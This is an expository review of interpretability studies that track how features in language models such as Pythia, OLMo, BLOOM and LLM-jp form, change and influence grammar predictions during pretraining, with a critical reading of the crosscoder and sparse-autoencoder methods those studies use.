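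These features must carry some information about the subject's number as well as marking phrases, because a feature that responded identically to "The teacher near the desk" and "The teachers near the desk" would have a difference of zero. This makes sense in the middle of the network, where the model has to bring the subject's number to the position just before the verb.

Ablation supported the estimates. Removing a few dozen of the highest-scoring features made performance collapse, while keeping only a few dozen preserved most of it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect. These results held across snapshots, for three other kinds of agreement sentence, and for an induction task. On the name task that Tigges and colleagues also studied, removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

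So the model's reliance on features changed during training even while it performed the same task. One feature replaced another as the most important, much as name-mover heads succeeded one another in Pythia-160M, but a feature that becomes less important hasn't necessarily disappeared. Its decoder norm may have fallen, its direction may have rotated, or later layers may have begun to respond more to another feature. Features 50159 and 69636 could also be one feature that the crosscoder split in two, since they mark the same thing with different accuracy. Ge and colleagues call this succession of features "component iteration" and don't separate its possible causes.

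They also don't report how long each feature was present before it affected the verb. They have the data to work this out, with a norm and an attribution score for every feature at each snapshot. Comparing the two curves would show whether many features have a gap like the one found for the German neuron. Bayazit and colleagues take a step towards this with relative indirect effect, a measure that compares a feature's causal importance across checkpoints.

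### A statistical phase and a feature-learning phase

The loss falls fastest before step 1,000, but hardly any emergent features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns simple token statistics, then forms sparse features to reduce the loss further. They call these periods the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

Their first evidence compares the model's predictions $P$ with true frequencies $Q$, estimated from 10 million tokens, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

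$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions match. The divergence fell quickly to low values both for single tokens and for tokens given the one before. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest values that a model could reach with only single-token or token-pair frequencies. This agrees with the finding of Belrose and colleagues that Pythia learns simple n-gram statistics first.

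The result shows that the model had learned these statistics, but doesn't rule out that it had also learned other things. Grammatical number, which He and colleagues decoded, was already present by step 512, and the German detectors probably were too, so the model had some linguistic information before the proposed second phase. That information may be in other layers, or in a form too dense for a crosscoder to separate into features.

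The second line of evidence is the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. Two features of length 1 at right angles each have $D = 1$. If their dot product is 0.5, each has $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$, so interference reduces the total from 2 to 1.6. In both Pythia models, the total over all features first fell and then rose around the turning point. In Pythia-160M it finally reached about 70% of the available dimensions, or roughly 540 of 768. Ge and colleagues conclude that the model compresses its initialization features to make room for new ones.

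But this measure also depends on the decoder norms. If one of the two features shrinks to a length of 0.1, its share drops to 0.04 and the other's rises to almost 1, for a total of about 1.04. As the weak feature grows back to full length, the total climbs to 1.6, even though the angle between the features never changes. Part of the rise after step 1,000 may therefore reflect the growing norms of emergent features rather than a rearrangement. Setting all active features to equal length and recomputing the total would test whether they had also rearranged.

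### Interpretable features in untrained models

The initialization features raise a problem for judging a dictionary by how well people or language models can describe its entries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual automated scores don't separate trained networks from random ones. So a clear description of what activates a feature isn't evidence that training produced it.

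This happens for the same reason that probes succeed on untrained models. Some information about each word remains after it passes through random weights, so a dictionary can contain a feature that fires on one word and is easy to describe. The initialization features that Ge and colleagues inspected in GPT-2 carried information about single tokens, while the emergent ones had more complex patterns.

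The objection is weaker for emergent features because the crosscoder includes the random model. If the norm correctly measures a feature's presence, a feature with almost no norm at step 0 and a large norm at step 5,000 can't be just a by-product of random weights. The complexity ratings are more vulnerable to the objection because they rely on automated descriptions of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and nobody rated the initialization features for comparison.

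### When a missing feature is really there

A crosscoder can also make a feature look absent from a model that has it. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They found that a standard crosscoder often made concepts look unique to the chat model when the base model had them too. They traced this to the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the size of a feature's contribution and can shrink its decoder vector to zero even though the feature is present. The crosscoder can also use different entries for the same concept in the two models.

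In a simplified case where a feature's true contribution has length $s$, training picks the length $x \geq 0$ that minimises $(s - x)^2 + \lambda x$. The penalty shrinks the contribution to $x = s - \lambda/2$, or to zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With Ge and colleagues' penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.3$, any contribution shorter than 0.15 would be reduced to zero.

The crosscoder replaces L1 with a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off for large contributions and so hardly shrinks strong features. For very small contributions, tanh nearly equals L1, so the cut-off stays at 0.15. Shrinkage probably delays the apparent formation of features only slightly, because this cut-off is tiny compared with the average activation length of 28 in Pythia-160M.

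The larger concern is that one concept can be split across different entries, because Ge and colleagues observed this in the features for repeated text. They argue that splitting wastes space in the dictionary and that merging unrelated features would add noise, so training should discourage both. This argument weakens as the dictionary grows and space becomes less scarce, and they saw more splitting in larger dictionaries. Minder and colleagues substantially reduced the errors in Gemma with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their size. Refitting the Pythia crosscoders with BatchTopK would show how many of the dates change.

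Ge and colleagues checked the decoder norm against another measure of whether a feature is present. For features from the smallest dictionary (6,144 entries), they trained a logistic probe at every snapshot to predict from that snapshot's activations alone whether the feature was active. If the norm tracks presence, the probe should make larger errors where the norm is small. The correlation between probe error and norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

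This is good evidence that the norm follows how easily a feature can be read from the activations. But a correlation shows only that a feature is harder to read at snapshots where its norm is tiny, not that it is unreadable there. For most emergent features, both measures change sharply around step 1,000, which could produce a high correlation even if their smaller, later changes didn't match. The check also used the dictionary in which splitting is least common, whereas the agreement results come from one 16 times as large.

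### A dictionary from the last checkpoint only

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied the same question in *The Birth of Knowledge*, using an ordinary SAE and 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They trained the SAE on the last checkpoint's final-token activations for 26,074 exam questions from subjects such as physics, law and history. Then they applied it unchanged to the earlier checkpoints and counted how many of its labelled concepts became active.

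Fewer than 3% of the features were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 points between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 points between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%. Concepts from physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those from history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000.

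The low starting point agrees with the turn Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000, but the later dates are less reliable. An SAE from the last checkpoint detects a feature only in its final direction, and the crosscoder results show that directions keep rotating after step 1,000. The SAE could therefore miss a feature that was already present at step 5,000 in a different direction. The SAE also keeps only one active feature per question. If early activations all share a large common component, the same few features may be strongest on every question, and the SAE would leave out the others.

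Both effects could also help explain the dip at step 30,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its representations at that point, or that optimisation was temporarily less effective. Fitting probes for the same concepts separately at steps 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 would distinguish a real loss of those concepts from a change in the directions that represent them.

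## When grammar features begin to affect predictions

Ge and colleagues dated features mainly by decoder norm, which measures whether a feature is present. Bayazit and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to checkpoints, but they dated features by use, estimating how much each one helps a model choose the right verb form. Their results show which set of features a model relied on at a given stage, and whether that set changed after the model's grammar stopped improving.

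### Three models and a test of verb agreement

Bayazit and colleagues studied the one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They looked for checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed sharply, and added one from the end of training. They then fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer's activations from two or three checkpoints at a time.

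| Model | Checkpoints (tokens) | Three-way comparison | Accuracy on verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1, 4 and 286 billion | Last three | Near chance at 128 million, above 90% by 4 billion, then stable |
| OLMo-1B | 2, 4 and 33 billion, 3 trillion | Last three | First rise at 2 billion, mostly level after 33 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6, 55 and 341 billion | Last three | Jump at 6 billion, level after 55 billion |

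The Pythia token counts appear to be based on 2 million tokens per step, which would put the checkpoints at steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. If so, the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens (steps 512 and 2,000) fall on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000.

For Pythia and OLMo, the team used 3,577 sentence openings from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For example, "The octopi" should be followed by "have", not "has". In harder cases, such as "The granddaughters of every customer", a singular noun separates the plural subject from its verb. Pythia seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens and the harder cases by 4 billion.

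Because the checkpoints are this far apart, a feature that affects predictions at 286 billion tokens but not at 4 billion could have started to affect them at any point in between, a span that covers nearly all of training.

### Influence as a share of the total

For each opening $x$, Bayazit and colleagues measured how strongly the model prefers the wrong verb form:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x) - \log p(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

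The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the increase in $m$ when the researcher sets the feature's strength to zero. A positive IE means the feature was helping. IE includes every route from the middle layer to the output, so it corresponds to the total effect in the study of the German neuron, not to the indirect part.

Suppose a model gives "are", the right form, a probability of 0.40 and "is" 0.10, but gives both 0.20 without a certain feature. Removing the feature raises $m$ from −1.39 to 0, so the feature's IE is about 1.4.

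Ablating 16,384 features separately would take too many runs, so the team estimated each feature's IE with integrated gradients. Like Ge and colleagues, they averaged slopes over ten points, but they started from a feature strength of zero. Bayazit and colleagues caution that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

To compare checkpoints, they introduced the relative indirect effect (RelIE), which is each checkpoint's share of a feature's summed effects:

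$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

An older measure, the relative decoder norm (RelDec), is the same kind of share calculated from decoder norms. Its usual form compares two checkpoints, but it extends easily to three, as in this invented example:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
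| RelIE | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Decoder norm | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of decoder norms | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The feature is about equally present at all three checkpoints, but it has most of its influence at the last one. A gap between formation and use would produce this pattern in a crosscoder.

RelIE doesn't show the size of an effect. A feature with effects of 1, 2 and 7 at three checkpoints gets the same scores (0.10, 0.20 and 0.70) as one with effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4, even though its effect is five times as large at every checkpoint. The model may therefore have used a feature early on even if its early share is low. Dating the start of that use requires the IE values themselves.

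### Were presence and use compared feature by feature?

Bayazit and colleagues had both measures for the same features and could have measured the gap directly, but their appendix instead compares each measure with real ablations. For each agreement test and pair of checkpoints, they ablated the ten most influential features one at a time and calculated how much more each ablation mattered at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. They then correlated the ranking of these ratios with the rankings by RelIE and by RelDec.

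For RelIE, the correlations averaged 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for RelDec. RelIE had an advantage because it estimates the same quantity that the ablations measure. The result is mainly good evidence that integrated gradients rank influential features in roughly the right order.

RelDec's weaker correlations suggest that a feature's presence and the model's use of it sometimes diverge. In one Pythia test on sentences with an intervening noun, RelDec's correlation between 128 million and 1 billion tokens was 0.316, while RelIE's was 0.934. But these figures don't show whether presence or use came first, or by how long. The test also included only the most influential features, so it left out any that were present but unused at both checkpoints.

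The released crosscoders make it possible to plot RelDec against RelIE for every feature without training new crosscoders. In a two-checkpoint comparison, many features with a RelDec near 0.5 and a RelIE near 1 would show that the model often represents grammatical information before it relies on it. Few such features would suggest that the model usually starts representing and using this information at about the same time, at least at this checkpoint spacing.

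### New influences after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy stayed about the same between 4 and 286 billion tokens, but the features it relied on changed. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint of the three-way comparison and labelled those they could interpret. The table groups these 24 features by where their influence was concentrated.

| Main influence at | Features | What they detect |
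|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 billion | 4 | Nouns in "-ists", the ending "-ans", artistic professions, singular nouns after "This" |
| 1 and 286 billion | 3 | "man", "woman", newlines |
| 4 billion | 7 | Plural nouns (three features), compound nouns, full stops; two unlabelled |
| 4 and 286 billion | 1 | Unlabelled |
| 286 billion | 9 | Prepositions, nouns formed from verbs, technical plural nouns, names (three), newlines (two); one unlabelled |

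Sixteen of the 24 features mattered mainly at one checkpoint, either 4 billion or 286 billion tokens, and only one mattered mainly at both. Bayazit and colleagues found a less extreme split among the 100 features with the largest effects. The most important of these were mainly common to the two later checkpoints, although many others belonged to just one.

The turnover may also look larger than it is, because a crosscoder can split one concept among several dictionary entries. The plural-noun detectors at 4 billion tokens and the technical one at 286 billion could be partly the same feature. The amount of turnover also depends on the cut-offs for "mainly". Feature 10523, which detects plural nouns for people, has RelIE values of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at the three checkpoints and counts as specific to 4 billion. If only the last two checkpoints are compared, its share at 286 billion is 0.31.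 That is just above the 0.3 boundary in the team's rule for pairs, so the feature would count as common to both.

The dictionary also fits the final model less well than it fits earlier checkpoints. Replacing the middle layer's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. An increase of 0.54 multiplies the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by about 1.7. The final model evidently uses much information that the dictionary misses, so the table may omit some late grammar features.

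Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors of particular words and endings are replaced by more abstract grammatical ones. A preposition detector, for example, could help with "The granddaughters of every customer" by marking the start of a phrase whose noun doesn't determine the verb's form. But only three of the nine features specific to the checkpoint at 286 billion tokens detect a grammatical class. Three others detect names and two detect newlines, neither obviously related to verb agreement.

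OLMo's results are also mixed. Detectors of noun phrases and of plural nouns for people's jobs affected predictions at both 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, which fits the team's account. But a detector of nouns formed from verbs, the kind that appeared late in Pythia, affected predictions only at 4 billion tokens. Three of the seven features specific to 3 trillion tokens detect newlines. The move from words to grammar looks more like a tendency than an order that every model follows.

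The feature labels add some uncertainty because their descriptions vary, although the team reduced the risk of bias by labelling the features without looking at their RelIE values. The main text describes feature 3852 as a detector of the letters "man", including in "manned aircraft", whereas the appendix calls it a detector of the singular noun. If the appendix is right, the feature could carry information about grammatical number, not only spelling.

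### Features that seem to return

Feature 3852 and feature 7489, which detects the singular noun "woman", both mattered at 1 billion tokens, mattered much less at 4 billion, and mattered again at 286 billion.

| Feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3852, "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 7489, "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 1641, newlines | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

The model may have stopped using these features and later started again. However, RelIE could also produce this pattern because it uses absolute values. Suppose the "man" detector helps early in training, with an IE of 0.5, then gradually becomes a hindrance, with an IE of −0.5. Its IE must pass through zero, so an early checkpoint, one near the crossing and a late one would have shares of about 0.5, 0 and 0.5, even though the model never returned to the earlier use. Bayazit and colleagues set IE values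 below 0.1 to zero, but they don't make clear whether this removed negative effects before they took absolute values.

Averaging can also hide a feature's use. If a feature helps by 0.3 on half the sentences and hurts by 0.3 on the rest, its average effect is zero even though the model uses it in every sentence. The cut-off can then exaggerate a small dip. Effects of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.12 should give shares of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.36, but the cut-off changes them to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The cut-off distorts large effects much less, but RelIE doesn't show whether the effects were large or small.

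Another feature could also have carried the same information at 4 billion tokens. Later layers might have come to rely on a more general detector of singular nouns, which would be a real change in the model, or the crosscoder might have split one feature into two entries, which would be an artefact.

The two-checkpoint crosscoders support the decline but not the return. In the comparison of 1 and 4 billion tokens, the detectors of "woman" and of words beginning with "man" had RelIE values of 0.28 and 0.10, so they mattered mainly at the earlier checkpoint. In the comparison of 4 and 286 billion tokens, no detector of either kind appears among the labelled top features, though such detectors may have regained some influence without reaching the top ten.

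Bayazit and colleagues report that features important at 1 and 286 billion tokens but not in between are relatively rare, and that many respond to punctuation, newlines or seemingly random tokens. This makes it less likely that grammar features generally fall out of use and return. RelDec would help explain why a feature loses importance at 4 billion tokens. If the feature's decoder norm stays high there, later layers must have changed how they use it. If the norm falls close to zero, the feature has either left the middle layer or moved to another entry in the dictionary. Pythia's many checkpoints after 4 billion tokens would show whether the loss of importance lasted or affected only one snapshot.

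### From one language to several in BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues report that language-specific grammar features in BLOOM, which was trained on text in many languages, gradually merge into multilingual ones. The clearest shift in their English and French tests came early, between 550 million and 6 billion training tokens. Five of the six features that mattered mainly at 550 million tokens responded to only one language, and one of these five detected the French conjunction "et". All five of the labelled features that mattered mainly at 6 billion responded to four or five languages, and one of them detected relative pronouns such as "who" and "that".

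These lists show that the model came to rely on multilingual features, but they don't show that the monolingual features merged. A multilingual detector could also form separately and make the monolingual ones unnecessary. To show merging, a researcher would need to track an English detector and its French counterpart during training and find that their decoder directions converge.

Multilingual features can lose influence during training, as English ones can, so the later results don't follow a simple progression. In the three-way comparison, a detector of English main verbs had 78% of its influence at 6 billion tokens, which fits the account, but a detector of plural nouns in six languages had 83% of its influence at the same point.

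The team also counted how many of the ten most influential features each pair of languages shared. For number agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, this overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion. Accuracy had changed little since 55 billion, so this is a second case of features changing after performance levelled off.

The function of these common features is less clear. At least seven of the features specific to 341 billion tokens appear in both the English and the French lists. Two of them detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label. The higher overlap could come from shared grammar, but it could equally come from how the model processes clause boundaries or from some other property of the prompts.

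Arabic and Hindi overlapped less with the other languages, and Hindi's overlap mostly involved punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that a common script and similar agreement rules make sharing easier. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) supports the second reason. It found across 57 languages that those with similar syntax share more of the units that respond to subject-verb agreement. The amount of data probably matters too. Hindi made up only 2% of the text used to fit the crosscoder, or about 8 million tokens, so the dictionary had little data for learning Hindi features.

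### A model trained on English and Japanese

In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in LLM-jp, a family of models trained mainly on English and Japanese. They fitted a separate SAE with 32,768 features to each checkpoint. They classed a feature as English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations came from that language, and as mixed otherwise.

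A mixed feature may represent a meaning common to both languages or just fire on unrelated words. To distinguish these cases, the team grouped the tokens that activate a feature by similarity of meaning and calculated

$$R = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}}{H_{\text{token}}}.$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy over individual tokens, which grows with the variety of tokens that activate the feature. $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy over groups of tokens with related meanings. If a feature fires equally often on four tokens, $R$ is 0.5 when they split evenly into two groups and 1 when they all belong to one group.

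In layer 14 of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, most features were mixed and had low $R$ up to about 400 million tokens. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, $R$ rose while the share of mixed features fell sharply. That share later rose again while $R$ stayed high, as the model acquired features such as one that fires on both "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. The share's later rise was strongest in the middle layers and in larger models. Bayazit and colleagues examined only BLOOM's middle layer, so their results may overstate how multilingual BLOOM is as a whole.

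In *How LLMs Learn*, an earlier version of the study, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) also labelled the first 100 features by hand at each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Features that detect single tokens became more common first, followed by features that detect concepts. For instance, one feature at step 10,000 fired on "known" in phrases like "also known as", while one in the finished model fired on definitions of terms in both languages. This agrees with the tendency in Pythia, but because each checkpoint has its own SAE, the study can't show whether a concept feature developed from an earlier token feature.

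These dates show when the features are present, but not whether the model uses them. To test whether the bilingual features are useful, Inaba and colleagues ran the finished model and a checkpoint from about 40 billion tokens on the same text. They measured the contribution of a set of 5,000 features to layer 14 of the finished model, then added a tenth of that contribution to layer 14 of the checkpoint. The table gives the checkpoint's perplexity, where lower is better.

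| Features added | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 | 22.43 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 | 22.28 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 | 22.17 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 | 21.96 |

Bilingual features lowered perplexity the most, by about 2% overall. They helped more with English than the English features did, and more with Japanese than the Japanese features did, so the advantage doesn't come just from covering both languages. However, the team didn't match the sets for how often or how strongly their features fire, and any set that transfers more information from the finished model should help more, whatever type of feature it contains.

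The improvement shows that later layers of the 40-billion-token checkpoint could already use some of the finished model's information. The ability to use a feature may therefore sometimes develop before the feature itself, the reverse of what happened with the German neuron. Alternatively, the earlier model may already have had weaker versions of the same features, which the intervention strengthened. Searching layer 14 of that checkpoint for the added directions, and ablating any that are already active, would help distinguish between these explanations.

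## Features whose firing pattern settles before their direction

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) report that a feature's firing pattern, meaning the tokens on which it is active and how strongly, settles far earlier than its direction. They trained separate SAEs for each checkpoint, as Inaba and colleagues did, but also linked features across checkpoints by firing pattern. This let them measure separately when a feature began to respond to its final set of tokens and when its decoder vector reached its final direction.

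### Linking the autoencoders

The team studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained one SAE on each of four layers. These were top-k SAEs, which keep only the strongest features on each token (here 32) and set the rest to zero. The team then ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and compared features at neighbouring checkpoints by the correlation of their activations:

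$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar a_u)(a_v(s) - \bar a_v)}{\lVert a_u - \bar a_u\rVert\,\lVert a_v - \bar a_v\rVert}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the activation of feature $u$ on token $s$ at the earlier checkpoint, and $a_v(s)$ is the activation of feature $v$ at the later one. The Hungarian algorithm pairs features one to one to maximize their total correlation. The team accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. Two features that each fire equally strongly on 100 tokens reach that threshold if they have just over 50 tokens in common.

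The analysis includes only features that fire on at least 0.5% of the tokens. A feature with no partner at the next checkpoint counts as dead, and one with no partner at the previous checkpoint counts as newly born. A chain of accepted pairs counts as one feature's history. Stecher and colleagues selected features whose chain was stable in at least four of the six snapshots after step 0, which gave 51 features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. They call these features persistent carriers and the whole set a scaffold.

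### How early the long-lasting features appear

In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 features (73%) were present by step 1,000, as were 29 of the 49 (59%) in Pythia-410M. About a third were already weakly active before training. Stecher and colleagues conclude that this set largely settles in the first 1% of training.

The selection rule guarantees part of this result. A feature that forms at step 60,000 and lasts to the end appears in only three snapshots, so it cannot qualify. Every selected feature must have formed by about step 40,000. The percentages rose when the team tried stricter rules for Pythia-160M, and the team interpreted this as stronger evidence of early formation.

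| Snapshots required | Latest possible first snapshot | Features selected | Present by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,000 | 51 | 37 (73%) |
| 5 | 10,000 | 43 | 37 (86%) |
| 6 | 1,000 | 37 | 37 (100%) |

The number of early features is 37 in every row. Only the number of later ones falls, because the stricter rules exclude them. But the original four-snapshot requirement doesn't force any feature to appear by step 1,000, so the 73% and 59% do show that early features outnumber later ones within the selected set. Testing whether early features last longer would require following all features for the same number of snapshots. For example, one could compare the share of features that appeared by step 1,000 and are still present three snapshots later with the same share for those that appeared by step 40,000.

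The selection criteria may also be stricter than the stated rule. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 reportedly survived to the end. With 3,198 features active at that step, about 340 would have survived, and all of them should have passed the six-snapshot rule. According to an appendix, the selected features also have a "monotonically sharpening decoder" and are "root-level", meaning that each has at least ten narrower features that fire mostly when it does. If the team selected for these properties too, the list of 51 leaves out most of the features that lasted.

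### How many births and deaths are real

A feature can seem to appear or disappear between checkpoints because two SAEs divided the same activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. Only 42% of the features had a counterpart in the other SAE, defined as a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors. If these SAEs had been compared as though they came from two checkpoints, the other 58% of features would have seemed to disappear and as many would have seemed new, even though the model was the same.

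Repeated matching makes such errors accumulate. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match each time, only $0.42^5$, or 1.3%, would be matched in all five comparisons from step 1,000 to the end. That is about 42 of the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M, close to the 37 that Stecher and colleagues list. The agreement is a coincidence, because some features recur far more reliably than others and the two studies match features differently. But the calculation shows that few features may match in every comparison even if the model keeps nearly all of them. Ge and colleagues used crosscoders, which need no matching between checkpoints, and found that most features formed in training lasted to the end.

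The SAEs in the life-history study were designed and trained in ways that make a mismatch more likely. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds share fewer features when their dictionaries are larger and more when they are trained for longer, and that top-k SAEs depend more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Stecher and colleagues used top-k SAEs with 64 times as many features as dimensions, or 49,152 for Pythia-160M. They trained each one for 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, about 256,000 tokens in total, although an appendix gives 128,000. Even with 256,000 tokens, each feature would activate only about 170 times on average during training. Counting only features that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens helps, because it excludes rare features that the SAE had little chance to learn.

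The measured rate of feature formation also depends on the spacing between checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues report that births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1% of training. But their longest gap between checkpoints is 40,000 steps, 40 times the first gap. If every comparison between checkpoints produced the same number of false births, the rate per step would fall 40-fold between those gaps without any change in the model. Births per comparison are more informative. In the table, each birth counts once for every sample token on which the new feature fires.

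| Steps | Comparisons | Births per comparison, 160M | Births per comparison, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,414,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 287,000 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | about 23,000 | about 21,000 |

These counts also fall steeply, so the spacing alone does not explain the slowdown. But the counts are weighted mostly toward broad features, so they could greatly understate turnover among narrow ones.

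One recorded mass death of features did involve a real change in the model. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. The team found that the layer's activations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions. Training an SAE on ten times as many tokens recovered only one more active feature at the end of training. The layer may still have carried the information behind the lost features in a form that these SAEs couldn't separate.

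Stecher and colleagues ran their own seed control, with three more initialisations for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, and also tried SAEs with a larger training budget. The number of long-lasting features varied by at most 12%, and in every run at least 70% of them had formed early with broad firing patterns. The procedure therefore selects a similar number of features each time, but not necessarily the same ones, since two runs could each find 51 features and share only half of them. The team could measure how many births and deaths are false by applying their usual matching rule to two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint. Every unmatched feature would be an error, because the model is identical.

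Seed dependence may be avoidable. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of top-k SAEs trained with different seeds. They argue that researchers should make such consistency a standard test. An average of 0.80 can include many features with no good counterpart, so this result doesn't directly contradict the 42%. It suggests that better-trained SAEs would give a more reliable record of when features form and disappear.

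### Breadth and the prediction of survival

Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would last. They used a logistic regression on six properties, most of them measures of how broadly and strongly a feature fires. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M, meaning that the regression scored a randomly chosen long-lasting feature higher than a randomly chosen other feature 80% of the time. For Pythia-410M, the AUC was 0.83.

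The score is much less useful for identifying individual features, because only 37 of the 3,198 candidates were long-lasting. Of the 37 candidates with the highest scores, only four were long-lasting, a precision of 10.8%. That is about nine times the rate expected by chance, but it leaves out the other 33 long-lasting features. Finding about half of the long-lasting features would require examining the top 370 candidates.

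The variety of contexts in which a feature fires was the strongest predictor. Broad features may last longer in the model itself, but they are also easier to match, because an SAE gets more examples to learn them from and their correlations are computed over more tokens. Paulo and Belrose found that the features that fired most often were the ones that recurred in all nine of their SAEs, though some frequent features had no counterpart. The result therefore supports a statistical link between early breadth and later detection, but does not show how much of that link comes from the model.

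It also doesn't show that firing patterns predict survival better than directions do, because the team didn't report a predictor based on directions.

### What their removal costs

To test whether the model depends on the long-lasting features, Stecher and colleagues ablated them together in all four layers, then did the same with two comparison groups of similar size. The first group, non-persistent roots, are also root-level features, but their history is stable in fewer than four snapshots. The second group, leaves, have no narrower features within their firing patterns, and the team matched them to the long-lasting features by layer and firing rate. The table gives the increase in loss over a model already running on the SAEs' reconstructions, with 95% intervals. For Pythia-160M, it also splits the long-lasting features by how confidently a language model could describe them.

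| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| All long-lasting | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |
| 32 long-lasting with clear meanings | 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17) | – |
| 19 long-lasting without | 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55) | – |

The loss is measured in nats (natural-log units), so an increase of 0.90 multiplies perplexity by about 2.5, and an increase of 0.52 multiplies it by about 1.7.

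In Pythia-160M, nearly all the damage comes from the 19 features without clear meanings. Most of these respond to fragments of text encoding, such as the replacement character that stands for an unreadable byte, or pieces of Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The 32 features with clear meanings, which detect things like word endings and discourse markers, account for almost none of the damage. When the encoding features are excluded, no measurable damage remains, though Stecher and colleagues argue that their result still holds. The features with clear meanings may still last through training, but the evidence doesn't show that Pythia-160M depends on them as a group.

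The wide interval for the 19 features suggests that removing them hurts the model a lot on a few passages and little on the rest. The Pythia-160M baseline is also poor, because replacing the last layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harms the model more than replacing them with their average. The intervals for long-lasting features and non-persistent roots overlap, and the team gives no interval for the difference, so the benefit of persistence at this size is uncertain.

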